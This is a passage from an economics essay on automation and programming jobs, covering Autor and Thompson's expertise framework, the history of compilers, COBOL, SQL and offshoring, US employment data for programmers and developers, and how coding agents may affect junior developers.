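Losing the harder tasks therefore opened inventory clerks' jobs to people with less training, whose competition held down pay. Accounting clerks were left mainly with hard tasks that fewer people could do well. An accounting clerk who was slow to resolve difficult discrepancies could once make up for it by recording many ordinary transactions, but computers now record those.

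Autor and Thompson tested this beyond two occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model's numerical representation of each description to work out which tasks had disappeared, stayed or been added. They then scored how much expertise each task required from the vocabulary in its description, treating a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare in ordinary English and belongs to a particular field. The method is crude, but occupations with higher scores paid more.

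Across 303 occupations, pay fell and employment rose where expert tasks had disappeared, while pay rose and employment fell where simple tasks had. Separately, occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them. An AI exposure score doesn't distinguish between losing simple tasks and losing expert ones.

NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* reports a similar result from a study of eight million job advertisements. As technology raised the skills needed for office support jobs, employment in those jobs fell and the college-educated women who held them earned more.

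What happened to the two clerk occupations could have other explanations. The growth of large stores and online shopping probably created many inventory jobs regardless of computers. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that accounting clerk jobs may have declined because companies already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1.

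### The simple part of programming or the expert part?

In Autor and Thompson's framework, a task can be expert work in one occupation and simple work in another. Turning a clear specification into working code is among the simpler things a senior developer does, but it may be the hardest thing a new graduate can do. If AI takes over this task, the senior's job should change as the accounting clerk's did, and the junior's as the inventory clerk's did. Juniors would earn less, but there would be more of them because the job would be easier to enter.

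So far, what has happened to juniors looks more like what happened to the accounting clerks instead. Fewer juniors are being hired, and base pay for those who still get jobs has barely changed. The framework can explain this if employers treat software development as one occupation in which juniors do the easy tasks. Removing those tasks raises the skill level someone needs to be useful, and juniors no longer reach it. The finding that companies became choosier about experienced engineers after buying Copilot also fits this explanation.

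Surveys also count an accountant who writes scripts with a coding agent as an accountant, so the inventory-clerk pattern could be lowering the price of simple code even while the number of junior developers falls.

The answer could change if agents also take over the expert part of mid-level work, such as finding difficult bugs. The model would then predict lower pay and easier entry, but only if companies still needed people for the remaining work.

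### Compilers and COBOL

Programmers have automated their own work since the 1950s. The earliest computers needed instructions in their own numeric code. To calculate someone's pay, a programmer wrote separate instructions to fetch the hours worked, fetch the hourly rate, multiply them and store the result. The programmer also had to keep track of where each number was in memory. A compiler produces these instructions from code that is easier for people to write. IBM released a compiler for Fortran, a language for scientific work, in 1957. COBOL, a language for business, followed around 1960. In COBOL, the same calculation could be written in one line, MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY.

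People called this "automatic programming". Some of COBOL's supporters hoped that managers would be able to read programs and perhaps even write them. A manager could read the line about pay, but someone still had to decide how to treat overtime, fractions of a cent and employees who changed jobs mid-month, and describe all of it unambiguously, which COBOL did little to make easier.

The US census counted about 12,000 computer specialists (a category that includes systems analysts as well as programmers) in 1960 and 2.5 million in 2000. The falling price of computers was probably the main cause of the growth, since every new machine needed software. Compilers made it possible to write that software at a reasonable cost, but we can't tell how many programmers there would have been without them.

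The job of coder did disappear. Some early computing projects separated programmers, who planned a calculation, from coders, who translated the plan into machine instructions. Compilers took over much of the translation, although the separation was already breaking down because coding had turned out to need more judgment than expected. Many coders could move into programming, which was growing and badly short of people, whereas junior programmers today face a much weaker job market.

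### Applications without programmers

By the late 1970s, companies wanted more programs than their data-processing departments could write. Fourth-generation languages let people describe the result they wanted instead of the steps for getting it. To list the customers in Texas who owed more than $500, a COBOL programmer wrote instructions to open a file, read each record, test the state and the amount, and print the matches. SQL, a language for querying databases, can express the whole request in one statement.

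In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981), the computing consultant James Martin argued that users should build many applications themselves with such tools. His argument started from a shortage of programmers, although the title sounds like a forecast of their unemployment. He reasoned that the number of computers was growing so much faster than the number of programmers that companies would have to use many computers without a programmer.

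Martin was partly right, because office workers did build many small applications, often in spreadsheets. Meanwhile, the number of programmers roughly doubled by the early 2000s. Professional programmers came to use SQL every day, and users who learned to write simple queries still asked programmers for complicated ones. As with spreadsheets, nobody seems to have measured how much programming work these languages replaced.

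The careers publisher Vault lists end users who write their own programs among the causes of programmers' more recent decline, along with AI and cheaper contractors abroad.

### Offshoring and the split between programmers and developers

Offshoring moved programming to cheaper countries instead of automating it. It grew quickly around 2000, when fast networks let American companies work with engineers in places such as India, and many commentators expected US programming jobs to follow. The easiest work to send abroad was work that a company could specify completely in writing. (Raymond and Dillon found no clear sign that Copilot had shifted more hiring to India.)

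The U.S. household survey has separate series for full-time employees working as computer programmers and as software developers. The software developer series ends in 2019.

| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 1,396,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 1,193,000 |
| 2008 | 470,000 | 955,000 | 1,425,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 | 2,139,000 |
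| 2025 | 352,000 | – | – |

Programmers' employment fell 29% in three years, while developers' employment hardly changed. Companies sending routine coding abroad and keeping design work at home would explain the difference, but the dot-com bubble burst in the same years, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. By 2019, the two groups together were 53% larger than in 2000, so the general fear that American programming would move abroad was wrong.

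The duties of the two occupations also overlap. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, programmers turn the designs of developers and engineers into code, then test and modify it. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as people who work out what users need and design software to provide it, though some also write the code. A company that starts calling its programmers "software engineers" can therefore move them from the shrinking occupation to the growing one without changing what they do.

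Between 2000 and 2019, programmers' employment fell by 264,000 and developers' rose by 1,007,000. Retitling programmers as developers can't explain all of the rise, because the two occupations together gained 743,000 jobs. The fall in programmers is much harder to interpret, because retitling could account for all of it.

The count of programmers also depends on how statisticians collect the data. In 2024, the household survey counted 325,000 full-time programmers, while the Bureau's employment projections, which rely mainly on reports from employers, counted 121,200 in total. People describe their own jobs in the household survey, and employers probably report many self-described programmers as developers.

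The long decline in programming jobs is a reason for caution about headlines that blame AI for the losses. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the number of computer programmers had dropped to its lowest level since 1980. Household survey figures show that the number fell by 337,000 between 2000 and 2025, but about four fifths of that fall came before 2023, when few companies had AI that could write much code. The number then dropped sharply to 325,000 in 2024 and rose to 352,000 in 2025, so part of the 2024 drop may have been noise in a small sample.

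Software developers' employment has continued to grow. Boston University's *Why hasn't AI killed the software developer jobs?* (2026) reports that the United States added more than 400,000 developer jobs after ChatGPT's release. It attributes this to demand, because developers' total output grew even faster than their output per person. Bessen's formula gives the same result when demand is elastic. Growth looks slower in other data. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* lists 1,693,800 developers for 2024, and the Bureau's projections data list 1,717,800 for 2025, an increase of only 24,000.

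### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

History gives some support to the common argument. Compilers, fourth-generation languages and spreadsheets all made some programming much cheaper, and the number of people who make software for a living kept growing over the long run. A Bureau of Labor Statistics study found no general acceleration of job losses in occupations that writers on automation often describe as doomed, but its employment data end in 2019, before any of today's coding tools were released.

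However, each of those tools did a fixed set of tasks. A better COBOL compiler translated code faster or caught more errors, but it still couldn't decide how a company should treat overtime. Programmers who moved from writing machine code to designing payroll systems could therefore expect that compilers wouldn't take over their new work. Coding agents, by contrast, can take on much longer tasks than they could a year ago. A junior who retrains to write specifications or test other people's code may find that agents can now do that work too.

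When spreadsheets made arithmetic much quicker, managers asked many more questions about their budgets, and they needed accountants to set up the calculations and interpret the results. If coding agents can build the additional software that companies want, even a large rise in demand for software may create few jobs for people.

The speed of job losses also matters. Accounting clerks' employment fell by about 1% a year between 1980 and 2018, slowly enough for companies to reduce staff through retirements and resignations. In the American payroll records, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% in less than three years. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an age group can shrink faster than a whole occupation as people turn 26 and leave it. Even so, the faster decline gives graduates much less time to choose another career.

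Totals can also hide a bad decade for beginners. Combined employment of programmers and developers didn't return to its 2000 level until 2008. Someone who graduated in 2001 and couldn't find a programming job could have waited seven years for one. By then, a classmate hired after graduation would have been at least a mid-level developer. The later boom created hundreds of thousands of jobs, but employers could fill the entry-level ones with newer graduates.

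Total employment in an occupation can also grow in the same year that employment among its young workers falls. Suppose an occupation has 100 people, eight of them under 26. If employment falls by 20% among those eight and rises by 4% among the other 92, the total grows by about 2%. The record level of software employment that Ip reports is therefore compatible with the steep fall among the youngest developers.

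Official forecasts have the same limitation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects the number of software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. Its previous forecast, in *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, was for growth of 15.8% between 2024 and 2034. It now expects about 1.89 million developers in 2035, fewer than the 1.96 million it had forecast for 2034.

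Even the growth that remains in the forecast may not help beginners much. According to Wagedex's *Software developers*, which republishes the Bureau's data, there should be about 95,300 openings for developers each year, about 82% of them to replace people who change occupation or stop working. When an experienced developer retires, a company can promote someone and hire a junior, as companies have usually done. It can instead hire another experienced developer, or give part of the work to agents and leave the junior job empty.
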